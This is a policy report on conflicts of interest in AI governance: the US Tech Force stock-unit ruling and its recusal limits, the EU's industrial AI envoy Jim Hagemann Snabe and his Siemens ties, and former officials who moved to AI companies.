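Technology companies pay much of a salary in restricted stock units. Each unit vests, or becomes one share, on a set date if the employee still works there. Anyone who resigns normally loses their unvested units, which can cost an experienced engineer hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kupor called this an "existential challenge" for the programme in the blog post *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026).

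If the units vest while the person works for the government, a private company is paying a federal employee, which section 209 forbids if the money is compensation for the government work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel addressed a hypothetical case from OPM in an opinion of 3 March 2026. In the hypothetical, a large listed company, Company A, awards an employee stock units in December 2024. In January 2026 the employee goes on unpaid leave and begins a 12-month term at an agency that buys from Company A. The units keep vesting every quarter during the term.

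The office asked whether there was "an intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government service. It has long used six factors to decide this:

| Factor | Facts the office assumed | How the office weighed them |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between agency and company | The company has contracts with the agency but many other customers | A concern if the agency is small and the contract large, or if the company depends on it |
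| Employee's power to help the company | GS-14 rank, discrete technology projects, no policymaking post, recusal | Recusal largely removes the concern |
| Company's stated intent | It confirms that it isn't paying for government work | Helps slightly, since few companies would admit otherwise |
| Signs of another motive | The shares reward past work and encourage staff to stay | Favourable if the award came before the nomination |
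| Same treatment for people outside government | Staff can also take medical, parental and other leave | Favourable, especially if the company has granted leave for other jobs |
| Payment on a basis unrelated to government service | The company fixed the amounts and dates in December 2024 | Favourable |

The office found no violation on these facts. Much of its reasoning followed a 2022 opinion that let a Stanford professor keep a cheap university mortgage while on leave for government work. Stanford had also given professors leave to teach in high schools or help start-ups, so leave for government service was clearly not special treatment.

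On the fifth factor, the Office of Government Ethics had questioned whether leave for personal reasons should count as a comparison at all. In its new opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel says that it does, though it carries much less weight than leave for other jobs. A company that has only ever granted medical and parental leave may therefore still pass. This is the weakest step in the argument. The law often requires companies to grant such leave, as the office points out, and leave granted because the law requires it reveals little about why a company also offers leave for government service.

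The office also said that a company should make any discretionary share awards before it decides on nominations, so that it can't use them to reward nominees for going. Staff in government must not get better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave, and the office thought a plan to keep paying their health insurance for up to 13 months might break this rule.

Kupor stressed that the opinion binds the whole executive branch and extends beyond technology, and said that OPM would use it to set up more exchange programmes. Courts need not follow the opinion, but the Justice Department also prosecutes violations of section 209 and is unlikely to charge someone for following its own advice.

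### What the opinion leaves open

OPM told the office that the typical recruit would be young, fairly inexperienced and on a standard pay package, so the office left out the complex packages of senior executives. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, however, an OPM spokesperson said the 100 or more managers were the people most likely to use the ruling. Experienced managers are more likely than junior engineers to have received shares at a boss's discretion, and the office was most cautious about discretionary awards.

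The office also left out start-ups, whose pay policies are less settled. This matters for AI because several partners, including OpenAI and Anduril, were still privately held in March 2026. Private companies often add a second condition to their stock units, so employees receive nothing until the company lists its shares or is sold. A stock market listing during someone's government term could release several years' worth of shares at once. The office assumed that vesting depended only on continued employment, so its reasoning doesn't cover that case.

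Many technology companies grant new stock units every year, and the office warned that an award made during government service could in some circumstances break the law. It also left undecided whether section 209's exception for a former employer's benefit plans, such as stock-bonus plans, covers stock units. It did not rule on any individual's case, because OPM had supplied all the facts.

Some of those facts may not hold in practice. The hypothetical term lasts 12 months, while Tech Force terms can last two years. OPM also described the recruits as staff without policymaking roles, but the Pentagon promised its War Force recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact", as Tucker reported in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026). The promise may be only recruitment talk, and it was aimed at young recruits. But a manager on leave who took a role with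 such access would fall outside the second factor as the office applied it.

### A worked example

The opinion gives the vesting schedule but no amounts. If Company A's award were worth $600,000, it would vest in 12 quarterly instalments of $50,000, from March 2025 to December 2027.

| | 2025, at the company | 2026, in government | 2027, back at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments that vest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
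| Value of the shares | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Federal salary | – | $150,000–$200,000 | – |

During the year in government, the employee would get 50 to 57 percent of their income from Company A. With a smaller award of $150,000, more typical of a junior engineer, the company's share would be 20 to 25 percent. If the term were two years, all eight remaining instalments of the larger award would vest while the employee was in government.

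None of the six factors concerns the size of the payment. The legal question is why the company pays, and here it would have paid the same $200,000 if the employee had not taken leave. That fairly answers the criticism that the money rewards government work, but the criticism that it divides the employee's loyalty is harder to answer.

The shares alone may give an employee of a very large company little incentive to favor it. On the first day in government, the employee holds $400,000 in unvested shares. If a decision added $1 billion to the value of a $3 trillion company, those shares would gain about $130. If a contract added $100 million to the value of a $3 billion company, they would gain more than $13,000. In both cases the job is the stronger tie, because the employee has to stay on good terms with the company to keep the shares vesting and to have a post to return to.

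### The critics and OPM's reply

Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), asked why the government was replacing its own workforce with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". Brown would accept recruits from industry if they gave up their old jobs first. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, was more worried about section 208 than about outside pay. Painter told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush White House, and that he would not make an ethics lawyer "babysit" someone in that position.

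OPM answered that the ruling gave "much-needed clarity" and would help it recruit. Kupor defended the idea more bluntly in January 2026: "I know the ethics lawyers hate me when I say this ..." He later told Rogelberg that he would not dismiss the risk of conflicts, but the government too often gives up a large benefit to avoid "some modicum of risk". He promised that OPM would not put someone from a company in a position to make a procurement decision.

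Kupor is right that few managers would come if a strict rule made them forfeit their unvested shares. The person in the example would lose $400,000 in exchange for a year on a federal salary. Brown's alternative would work mainly for people who are already rich or early in their careers. However, the government could have bought out the shares, or offered the jobs first to some of the experienced people it had just pushed out. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for vacancies they are qualified to fill, but Kupor said this rule doesn't apply to the Tech Force because of the way agencies hire for it.

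In August 2026, CREW asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner, according to its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026). CREW also raised questions about his part in choosing the partners. The allegations are unproven, but they concern the official who designed the programme's safeguards.

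### What recusal costs an agency

The Office of Legal Counsel relied more on recusal than on any other assumption it was given. The duty to recuse is broad, and managers on leave could not end it by selling their shares, because they are still the company's employees. Ethics regulations let university staff on leave work on general matters that affect their university, but make no similar exception for staff on leave from companies.

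How much work a manager on leave must stay out of depends on the manager's employer. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion in cloud computing orders, and all four are now Tech Force partners. A manager on leave from Microsoft would have to stay out of every order that Microsoft might win, including those Amazon won, since losing an order also affects Microsoft. Palantir, another partner, already supplies AI to the Pentagon, as Kupor noted in Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*.

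If 12 of an agency's 20 software projects involve choosing, renewing or judging a product that Microsoft or a competitor sells, a manager from Microsoft can lead only the other eight. A manager from Uber, which is also a Tech Force partner, could probably lead nearly all 20. The agency therefore gets the least use out of the people who know its main suppliers best, although that knowledge is the reason to hire them.

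Kupor's promise about procurement covers only part of the problem, because engineers' design choices often determine what an agency buys long before it signs a contract. If a manager from Amazon designs a benefits system around a database that only Amazon sells, the later competition is a formality. Section 208 should also keep the manager out of that design decision if it would predictably benefit Amazon. But someone in the agency has to notice the connection, and the experienced engineers best able to do so left in 2025.

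Recusal also doesn't limit what the manager learns. Someone who works in an agency for a year hears which systems are failing and which it plans to replace. Passing on a rival's bid is illegal, but the manager will still know the agency's plans after returning to their company. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) describes an earlier exchange programme that barred participants from non-public, company-sensitive information and stopped their employers from recovering the cost of their salaries through federal contracts. Both rules would suit the Tech Force.

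The restrictions after the term ends are light. The one-year lobbying ban does not cover Tech Force managers, because GS-14 basic pay is below the ban's pay threshold and they are not on loan under the federal exchange programme. They could contact former colleagues the day after leaving about any contract they hadn't worked on.

The young fellows have no company to recuse themselves from, so recusal rules limit their work little at first. Their incentives resemble those of the patent examiners, who favoured law firms that might hire them. The fellows know from the start that their jobs will end, and OPM advertises that 37 companies have agreed to consider hiring them. A fellow comparing two AI products may be thinking of applying for a job with one of the sellers. The prospect of a job could also make fellows work harder, and the programme is too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

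An agency can reduce these problems by choosing where people go. The Office of Legal Counsel suggested that a company with unusually close ties to an agency might refuse leave for work there, though the office didn't think the law required this. OPM could apply that rule to every manager and send people from cloud companies to agencies that buy their cloud services elsewhere. At the Pentagon, which buys from nearly all the large suppliers, the rule would exclude most of the partners that know its systems. Staff who aren't on leave from any of those suppliers would have to compare them, which is the kind of help 18F used to give.

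## The European Commission's envoy for industrial AI

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI, meaning AI used in factories, transport, health care and similar sectors. He was allowed to keep chairing the supervisory board of Siemens, whereas a manager on leave to the Tech Force stops working for the company while in government. Siemens is a German company that makes trains, industrial software and equipment for automating factories. It had been among the companies that lobbied hardest to loosen the EU's AI Act.

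Snabe, a Dane, was joint chief executive of the software company SAP from 2010 to 2014 and has chaired Siemens' board since 2018. As envoy he is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, advising the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission justified the choice in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* by citing expertise that was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". The Commission has more than 30,000 staff, and its AI Office recruits its own technical specialists, so Snabe probably adds experience of running large industrial companies, which few officials have.

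### The ties he suspended and the ties he kept

Snabe had roles at five organisations that EU policy on AI could help or harm. The Commission's announcement dealt with two of them and did not mention Siemens.

| Organisation | Snabe's tie | Its interest in the envoy's work | What the Commission said in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Chairman of the supervisory board | Sells factory automation and industrial software | He can stay |
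| Google Cloud | Advisory board member | Sells computing power and AI models | He suspends his membership |
| C3.ai | Board member, shares worth over $4 million | Sells AI software to large organisations | He suspends his membership |
| Bloom Energy | Board member, shares | Sells on-site power generation for data centres | Nothing specific |
| Temasek | Board member | Singapore's state investor, with stakes in Nvidia, Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba | Nothing specific |

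The shareholding details come from The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), an open letter from four campaign groups, based partly on filings with the US securities regulator. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), Commission spokesman Balázs Ujvári said that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards "including" Google Cloud and C3.ai, but he did not list the others.

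Siemens is the strongest of these ties, and Snabe openly kept it. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers who run the company, and German law requires its members to act in the company's interest. Snabe therefore has a duty to Siemens while also being required, as an EU adviser, to serve only the Union. His advisory seat at Google Cloud matters much less, and he can return to it in April 2027.

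Suspending a board seat also does not affect share ownership. If C3.ai's share price rose by a quarter because European manufacturers started buying more AI software, Snabe's reported holding would gain about $1 million. The Commission has not said whether he had to sell any holdings. By contrast, the White House published its reasons for letting David Sacks keep some of his.

The Commission says Snabe's role at Siemens creates no conflict of interest. On 5 June, Ujvári promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but would not describe them, citing data protection (Cuomo 2026, *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special*). Another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission stood fully behind the AI Act and the adviser was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

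Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and the full conflict assessment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). The Commission answered in August that, for privacy reasons, it could not release documents from the assessment (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*).

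That answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier practice. In 2017 the European Ombudsman noted that the Commission usually released advisers' declarations of activities and signed conflict-of-interest statements on request, and seemed to have no trouble getting the advisers' consent.

### What the Ombudsman had already advised

The Ombudsman made that observation at the end of an inquiry into special advisers opened in May 2016. It had already found maladministration in two individual cases, and this time it inspected the files on every adviser the Commission had appointed in 2015 and 2016. For three of these advisers, the Commission had announced the appointment in a press release before the conflict check was complete. The Ombudsman called this "very damaging" because it made the check look like a formality. In 2016, the Commission changed its procedure so that the personnel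 department sends its advice before the appointment.

The inquiry also showed that the Commission finds a conflict when there is a "specific link" between an adviser's outside work and the advice, but not when there is only a "theoretical link". This distinction is similar to the American term "particular matter", which has no equivalent in the EU's staff rules. The Commission gave the example of a member of a food company's supervisory board. That person could advise on simplifying taxes in general, since the company would be affected only like everyone else, but advice on VAT rates for food companies would raise a conflict. The Ombudsman agreed, but wanted the signed statement to rule out the VAT advice expressly.

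Snabe's case looks more like the advice on food VAT. His subject is how European industry should adopt AI, and Siemens is one of Europe's main suppliers of the systems industry would use it in. His mandate is also so broad that a narrow exclusion would be difficult. It covers data centres, chips, language models, cloud services and AI applications in every industrial sector. The Ombudsman had warned that a loosely worded mandate can make conflicts hard or impossible to identify.

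The Commission could fairly reply that any industrialist with enough experience to be useful would have similar ties. But that is a reason to accept a conflict openly, and its own paperwork allows for this. The commissioner signs a statement either that there is no conflict, or that there may be a risk to the Commission's reputation, which the commissioner accepts because of specific safeguards. The public doesn't know which option the Commission used for Snabe.

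The Ombudsman also found in 2017 that the Commission could not explain how it judged the risk when an adviser sat on, or chaired, the supervisory board of a company active in the field they were advising on. That finding closely matches his situation.

The inquiry ended with ten suggestions:

- **Assessing conflicts:** draw up examples of situations that could rule out an appointment or require safeguards, define advisers' duties as specifically as possible, and ask for contracts or client lists where necessary.
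- **Safeguards:** write measures that are clear and specific to each person, and keep confidential information away from advisers who could use it in their other work.
- **Changes during the term:** state more clearly that advisers must report any change in their activities, and require them to declare a new activity within two months.
- **Publication:** publish the declarations of activities and signed statements with the advisers' consent, explain what special advisers do, and say whether each one is paid and for how many days.

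The suggestion about confidential information is probably the most important for someone in Snabe's position. If he learned which kinds of factory AI the Commission planned to subsidise, he could use that knowledge when Siemens' board discussed strategy, without telling anyone.

The Ombudsman can recommend changes but can't impose them, and the procedure still failed in a later case. An adviser to the EU's foreign policy chief told the Commission in May 2020 that she had a new role at an energy company. Her contract began on 8 July. The personnel department did the mandatory conflict check only in August, after a request for access to documents alerted it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 724/2021/AMF*.

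Campaign groups complained in April 2021, but the Ombudsman did not open an inquiry. The contract had just expired, the Commission had admitted its mistake, and it had apparently never used the adviser's services. The decision was reasonable in this case, but it shows that a complaint about a short appointment can lose much of its force if the appointment ends first.

### The complaint about Snabe

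On 10 June 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment. They argued that no safeguard could make him impartial.

The groups overstated their case with "no safeguard". If Snabe had left Siemens for ten months and sold his shares in AI and data-centre companies, the only remaining concerns would have been his outlook and the prospect of his return, which the Commission accepts in most people it hires from industry. The groups had a stronger argument about Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, because the Commission's own description of the job includes "a particular focus on AI infrastructure, including data centres".

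Three months later the groups had received no answer. On 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reported that the Ombudsman had asked the Commission to respond to the groups. The inquiry was narrow at that stage. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) describes it as a request to correct the failure to reply, which the Commission could have satisfied by sending a letter.

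The case has since become more serious. The European Ombudsman's case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), concerns whether the Commission followed the staff rules and its own rules on special advisers when it appointed Snabe. The page lists the issues as a failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest and a failure to be proactively transparent. These labels describe the complaint and are not findings against the Commission.

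An Ombudsman inquiry could settle what the parliamentary question did not, because the Ombudsman can inspect Commission files that the public can't see. By early December, neither a finding nor any Commission reply to the campaign groups was public. The 2016 inquiry took almost 13 months, though it covered many more files. Snabe's term has less than four months left, so a ruling may well come after he leaves.

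### What Siemens wanted from the AI Act

Siemens, which spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, wanted the EU to take "sectoral AI" out of the AI Act, according to the campaign groups' letter. The term covers AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Under the original Act, AI that worked as a safety component in a machine could count as high-risk if the machine needed an outside safety check. Its maker then had to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight, as well as follow machinery law. Manufacturers called this double regulation.

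The German government took up the argument. In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, with Siemens executives present, said at the Hannover trade fair that industrial AI should be freed from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket". On 7 May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act and include an industrial exemption. Germany had led the push for that exemption, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

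The exemption puts AI embedded in machinery under machinery law instead of the AI Act, unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety. On that description, the Act would not cover software that predicts when a motor will wear out, but it would cover a system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. Siemens got part of what it wanted. The amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and gave AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

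Critics treated the appointment and the exemption as parts of one story. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, said of Siemens that it had fought AI rules for itself and that "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". The dates rule out the simplest version of that story:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Merz calls for looser rules on industrial AI |
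| 7 May | Parliament and member states agree on the exemption |
| Mid-May | Von der Leyen floats the idea of an AI envoy to business leaders |
| 3 June | The Commission appoints Snabe |
| 27 July | The amended Act comes into force |
| 30 November | Snabe delivers his blueprint |

Snabe can't have won the exemption as envoy, because negotiators agreed on it before the post existed. He was in office for the last eight weeks before the law took effect, but EU institutions rarely reopen a finished deal. Any contribution he made before May was as chairman of a company that was lobbying, and there is no public record of what he did himself. Van Sparrentak's word "decide" also overstates his role, since special advisers have no power to make decisions.

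More likely, the policy influenced the choice of envoy. Von der Leyen wanted lighter rules and faster adoption of AI, the May deal delivered some of that, and she then chose an adviser who shared the aim. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy*, similarly described the post as a signal that Brussels was turning from regulation to competing with the United States and China. The same selection problem makes Sacks's influence hard to measure. The Commission would probably have pursued the same general policy with another envoy.

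Much was still undecided in June, however. On the day it appointed Snabe, the Commission launched a package on technological sovereignty that included a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. EU laws usually take more than a year to pass, so his advice could still affect these. It could also influence which projects get public money, how strictly the Commission interprets the machinery exemption, and whether it proposes to loosen the rules again.

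### The blueprint of November 2026

Snabe was due to write a report by March 2027 but delivered a blueprint four months early, telling a press conference on 30 November that AI was moving too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). According to the blueprint, Europe has 12 to 18 months to build momentum. Its main recommendations are to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030, set up a European chip design house, and develop European language models and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. It also selects six sectors for using AI: health, transport, advanced manufacturing, farming and food, defence and space, and robotics.

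The computing target is more ambitious than it sounds because the world's total capacity is growing. If that total only doubled by 2030, Europe would need at least six times its current capacity.

Several companies with ties to Snabe would benefit from this programme. Siemens sells to manufacturers and railways, has a large stake in a maker of medical scanners, and owns a leading supplier of chip design software. Bloom Energy could sell generators to the new data centres, and Temasek owns shares in Nvidia, whose chips would probably be used in many of those centres.

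But most of the programme looks like existing Commission policy. In April 2025 the Commission had already set out to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Its October 2025 strategy for applying AI covered all six sectors that Snabe chose. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, reports in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* that Snabe advised commissioners in September 2026 to use AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models. That advice suits a company that sells industrial applications, but the view was common among European officials long before he arrived.

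The blueprint calls for simpler rules and faster certification, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Much of what Siemens makes must be certified as meeting safety requirements before it goes on sale.

In June, when asked about Siemens' lobbying, the Commission said that the adviser would deal only with innovation and would not be involved in "legislative or regulatory aspects". This was not quite consistent with his published mandate, which included coherence between innovation and the EU's legislative framework. His main published work now includes advice on rules that apply to Siemens' products. Faster certification may well be good policy, and it could help smaller manufacturers more than Siemens because the process is proportionately more expensive for them. But the assurance about his role, one of the few safeguards the Commission described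 in public, has turned out to be unreliable.

Von der Leyen said the Commission would review the recommendations and act on them, but the blueprint is non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, had doubted from the start that an envoy could achieve much, because he saw expensive energy and a shortage of capital as Europe's main obstacles. If he is right, the appointment may do more for the standing of Snabe and Siemens in Brussels than for European industry.

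Evidence of Snabe's influence would have to be proposals that match the blueprint and differ from the Commission's existing plans. A certification reform in 2027 would be the best candidate, though Germany and the machine makers would also be asking for it.

### Two other contested appointments

The Commission was less successful with Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale whom it named chief economist of its competition department in July 2023. The chief economist advises on mergers and antitrust cases, including those against large technology companies. Scott Morton had been the top economist in the US Justice Department's antitrust division and had consulted for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said Scott Morton would stay out of the few cases affected. Prominent economists, including the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, defended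 the choice.

French politicians, including President Emmanuel Macron, objected mainly that the job should go to a European. Scott Morton withdrew eight days after the announcement, citing the political controversy. Recusal could have dealt with her conflicts much more easily than it can with Snabe's, because hers were in the past and mostly limited to identifiable cases. Her withdrawal had more to do with her nationality than with the Commission's standards on conflicts of interest.

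Ireland's case involves a much more powerful office. Its Data Protection Commission leads enforcement of EU privacy law against Meta, Google and TikTok, which have their European headquarters there, and it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. In September 2025 the Irish government chose Niamh Sweeney as one of the regulator's three commissioners. She had worked for several years in public policy, which includes lobbying, for Facebook and then WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission, which replied that such appointments were a matter for the member state.

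| | Link to industry | Power in the public post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Morton | Past consulting | Advice on individual competition cases | Withdrew before starting |
| Sweeney | Past employment | Joint decisions on investigations and fines | In office since October 2025 |
| Snabe | Current chairmanship, board seats and shares | Advice on policy and spending | In post, with an Ombudsman inquiry open |

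Sweeney no longer works for Meta, so she doesn't have Snabe's divided duty, though her contacts and outlook may still matter. Her influence should be somewhat easier to test than his, because the Irish authority publishes its major decisions and other European privacy regulators can object to a draft they consider too weak. But there are few cases, and the three commissioners decide together. Snabe advises von der Leyen privately, so outsiders can judge little beyond what he publishes.

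## Officials who left for AI companies

Snabe advises the Commission while he chairs Siemens. Others, including the first director of the US office that tests AI models, have left public posts to join AI companies. They no longer make public decisions, so the concern is how they used their power before they left and what they can do for their new employers.

### Elizabeth Kelly and the first testing agreements

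Elizabeth Kelly advised President Biden on economic policy and helped write the October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. An official told TIME that she had worked on the order from the beginning. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named her the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in the week of 7 February 2024 (ANSI, 2024).

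That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute their major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. Kelly left on 5 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She joined Anthropic the same year and is now its head of beneficial deployments, a job that Concordia's short biography *Elizabeth Kelly* describes as ensuring that AI benefits all humanity.

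There is almost no evidence here for the kind of comparison that showed patent examiners favouring future employers. NIST described the same terms for Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, and under Kelly the institute published one evaluation of a model from each company. The executive order also put the same duties on both.

Kelly had an obvious reason to leave that was unrelated to Anthropic, since she was a political appointee and Trump had repealed the executive order on his first day. No public evidence suggests that she was considering a job at Anthropic in August 2024, though any such evidence would probably be in private records.

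Anthropic gained someone who knows how government evaluators work. Her knowledge could help the company build safer models, but it could also just help it do better on the tests, without benefiting the public. The latter is less likely because her job is not a lobbying post. If her government pay was high enough to make her subject to the one-year ban on lobbying her old department, that ban ended in February 2026.

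### Counting the Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project, the campaign group that has criticised Sacks and his council, began publishing a list of such moves in August 2026. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior staff on 3 August. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir.

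Fewer than half of the people work for those four companies. The rest work for a wide range of employers, because the researchers counted any firm that depends heavily on AI rather than merely using it. These employers include chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. The researchers found the people through targeted searches, judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

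This method is reliable for individual moves, which anyone can check, but much less so for the total, because searching by hand misses people without public profiles. The researchers also give no figure for how many senior officials went to banks, universities or law firms. A president appoints about 4,000 people, and nearly all of them lose their jobs when the other party wins. If everyone on the list had been a political appointee, 100 people would be about 2.5 percent of those 4,000, which doesn't look like a mass migration. The list includes some career officials, so the true share is probably lower.

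The Revolving Door Project says openly that it wants the next Democratic president to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. InfluenceWatch, run by a conservative research group, describes the project as part of the left-of-centre Center for Economic and Policy Research. The project concedes that the Trump administration may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found work outside AI. It also treats every hire as a sign that the company is seeking political power, whatever the person does there. Its list of Biden staff can't show whether one party's officials move to AI companies more than the other's, because a separate series, "AI Villains", covers Trump's officials.

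The jobs themselves are more informative than the total:

| Person | Work under Biden | Work at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Dwyer | Directed the $39 billion portfolio of chip-factory subsidies | OpenAI |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Led the national security division of the same subsidy office | OpenAI |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Pentagon official for special operations | Heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government |
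| Sasha Baker | Pentagon and National Security Council | National security policy at OpenAI |
| Joel Meyer | Homeland Security, including its first AI task force | Heads Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology and national security at the National Security Council | National security policy at Anthropic |

The subsidies that Dwyer and Schwartz handled went to chip manufacturers. Their later employer, OpenAI, benefits from more chip factories, but so does every company that buys computing power. The link between their decisions and OpenAI is therefore weak.

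Chhabra's case is stronger, because the council developed the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China while he worked there, and Anthropic has lobbied to keep and tighten such limits. But the first broad controls date from October 2022, when Anthropic was a small start-up without a public product, and hardly anyone would have shaped national policy in the hope of working there. When the last one, the diffusion rule, came in January 2025, Anthropic was already a large employer, but the rule continued the earlier policy. A company that believes in export controls would also have good reason to hire someone who had spent years designing them.

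### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026. His case is better documented than most because he writes a newsletter and has explained the move himself.

Ball worked at the White House science office, OSTP, from April to August 2025 and was the main staff author of the AI Action Plan, published that July. *Dean Ball*, a critical profile from the Revolving Door Project, also calls him the primary architect of two executive orders from the same month, one to speed up environmental permits for data centres and the other to promote exports of American AI. He then returned to think tanks for almost a year before joining OpenAI, where he leads a new team, Strategic Futures. The team works on catastrophic risks, AI systems that improve themselves, the labour market, and relations between AI companies and governments. It drafts proposals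 for legislation as well as rules for OpenAI's own conduct.

OpenAI had an interest in nearly everything Ball worked on. It was building very large data centres, wanted to sell abroad and was lobbying against state AI laws, which the plan discouraged. In March 2025, a month before he started, the company had published its own proposals for the plan. The final version included several of them, such as faster permits and more use of AI in government, but left out OpenAI's request for legal protection when it trains models on copyrighted work. The plan also encouraged models that anyone can download, which compete with the products OpenAI sells, although the company released two such models a couple of weeks later.

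OpenAI's rivals wanted most of the same things. Anthropic had also asked for more power and faster permits for data centres, so an official trying to please any large AI developer would have written much the same passages on construction.

Ball's opinions also predate both jobs. In 2024, as a think-tank researcher, he opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI also fought. In *That Untravell'd World*, the announcement of his move, he writes that he had been thinking about joining an AI developer for a few months when OpenAI approached him, and that "we share many of the same objectives and values". By his account, he had the idea well after he left the White House, which would rule out the career-incentive effect. Only he can confirm that, but the shared outlook explains the plan just as well without that effect.

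American law did little to restrict the move. The lifetime ban on lobbying covers only matters involving specific parties, so it did not apply to his work on the national AI strategy. If the one-year ban on contacting his old office applied to him, only a few weeks of it were left when he started.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that the company would benefit from having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking". Axios itself emphasised Ball's knowledge of government. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) linked the hire to OpenAI's planned stock-market listing and described the company as "recruiting for the rules as hard as for the research".

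Two weeks after Dean Ball started at OpenAI, his connection to the administration looked more like a liability. Ball wrote on X that the administration would eventually decide that "their best strategy" was to make using Chinese AI models legally risky. David Sacks asked whether he was promoting regulatory capture, since such a policy would help OpenAI. Ball replied that he had been making a prediction and did not think the policy was a good idea. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". The article suggested that the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny.

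Ball had negotiated the freedom to write without OpenAI's approval, except on subjects such as lawsuits and unreleased products. His team's blog, which the company launched in August with Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), carries a notice that posts reflect only their authors' views. He used some of that freedom in an October lecture, urging his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably take over from people (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). But the dispute with Sacks suggests that officials will still read his views on regulation as OpenAI's.

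### Knowledge, contacts and earlier favours

Former officials have the most to offer AI companies in security and procurement. The Pentagon and the civilian agencies buy through slow procedures that outsiders find hard to follow. Someone like Mulligan or Meyer knows what a security review requires, which office controls a budget and why a promising trial may never become a contract. The government can also benefit if this knowledge stops the company from offering products the government could never use.

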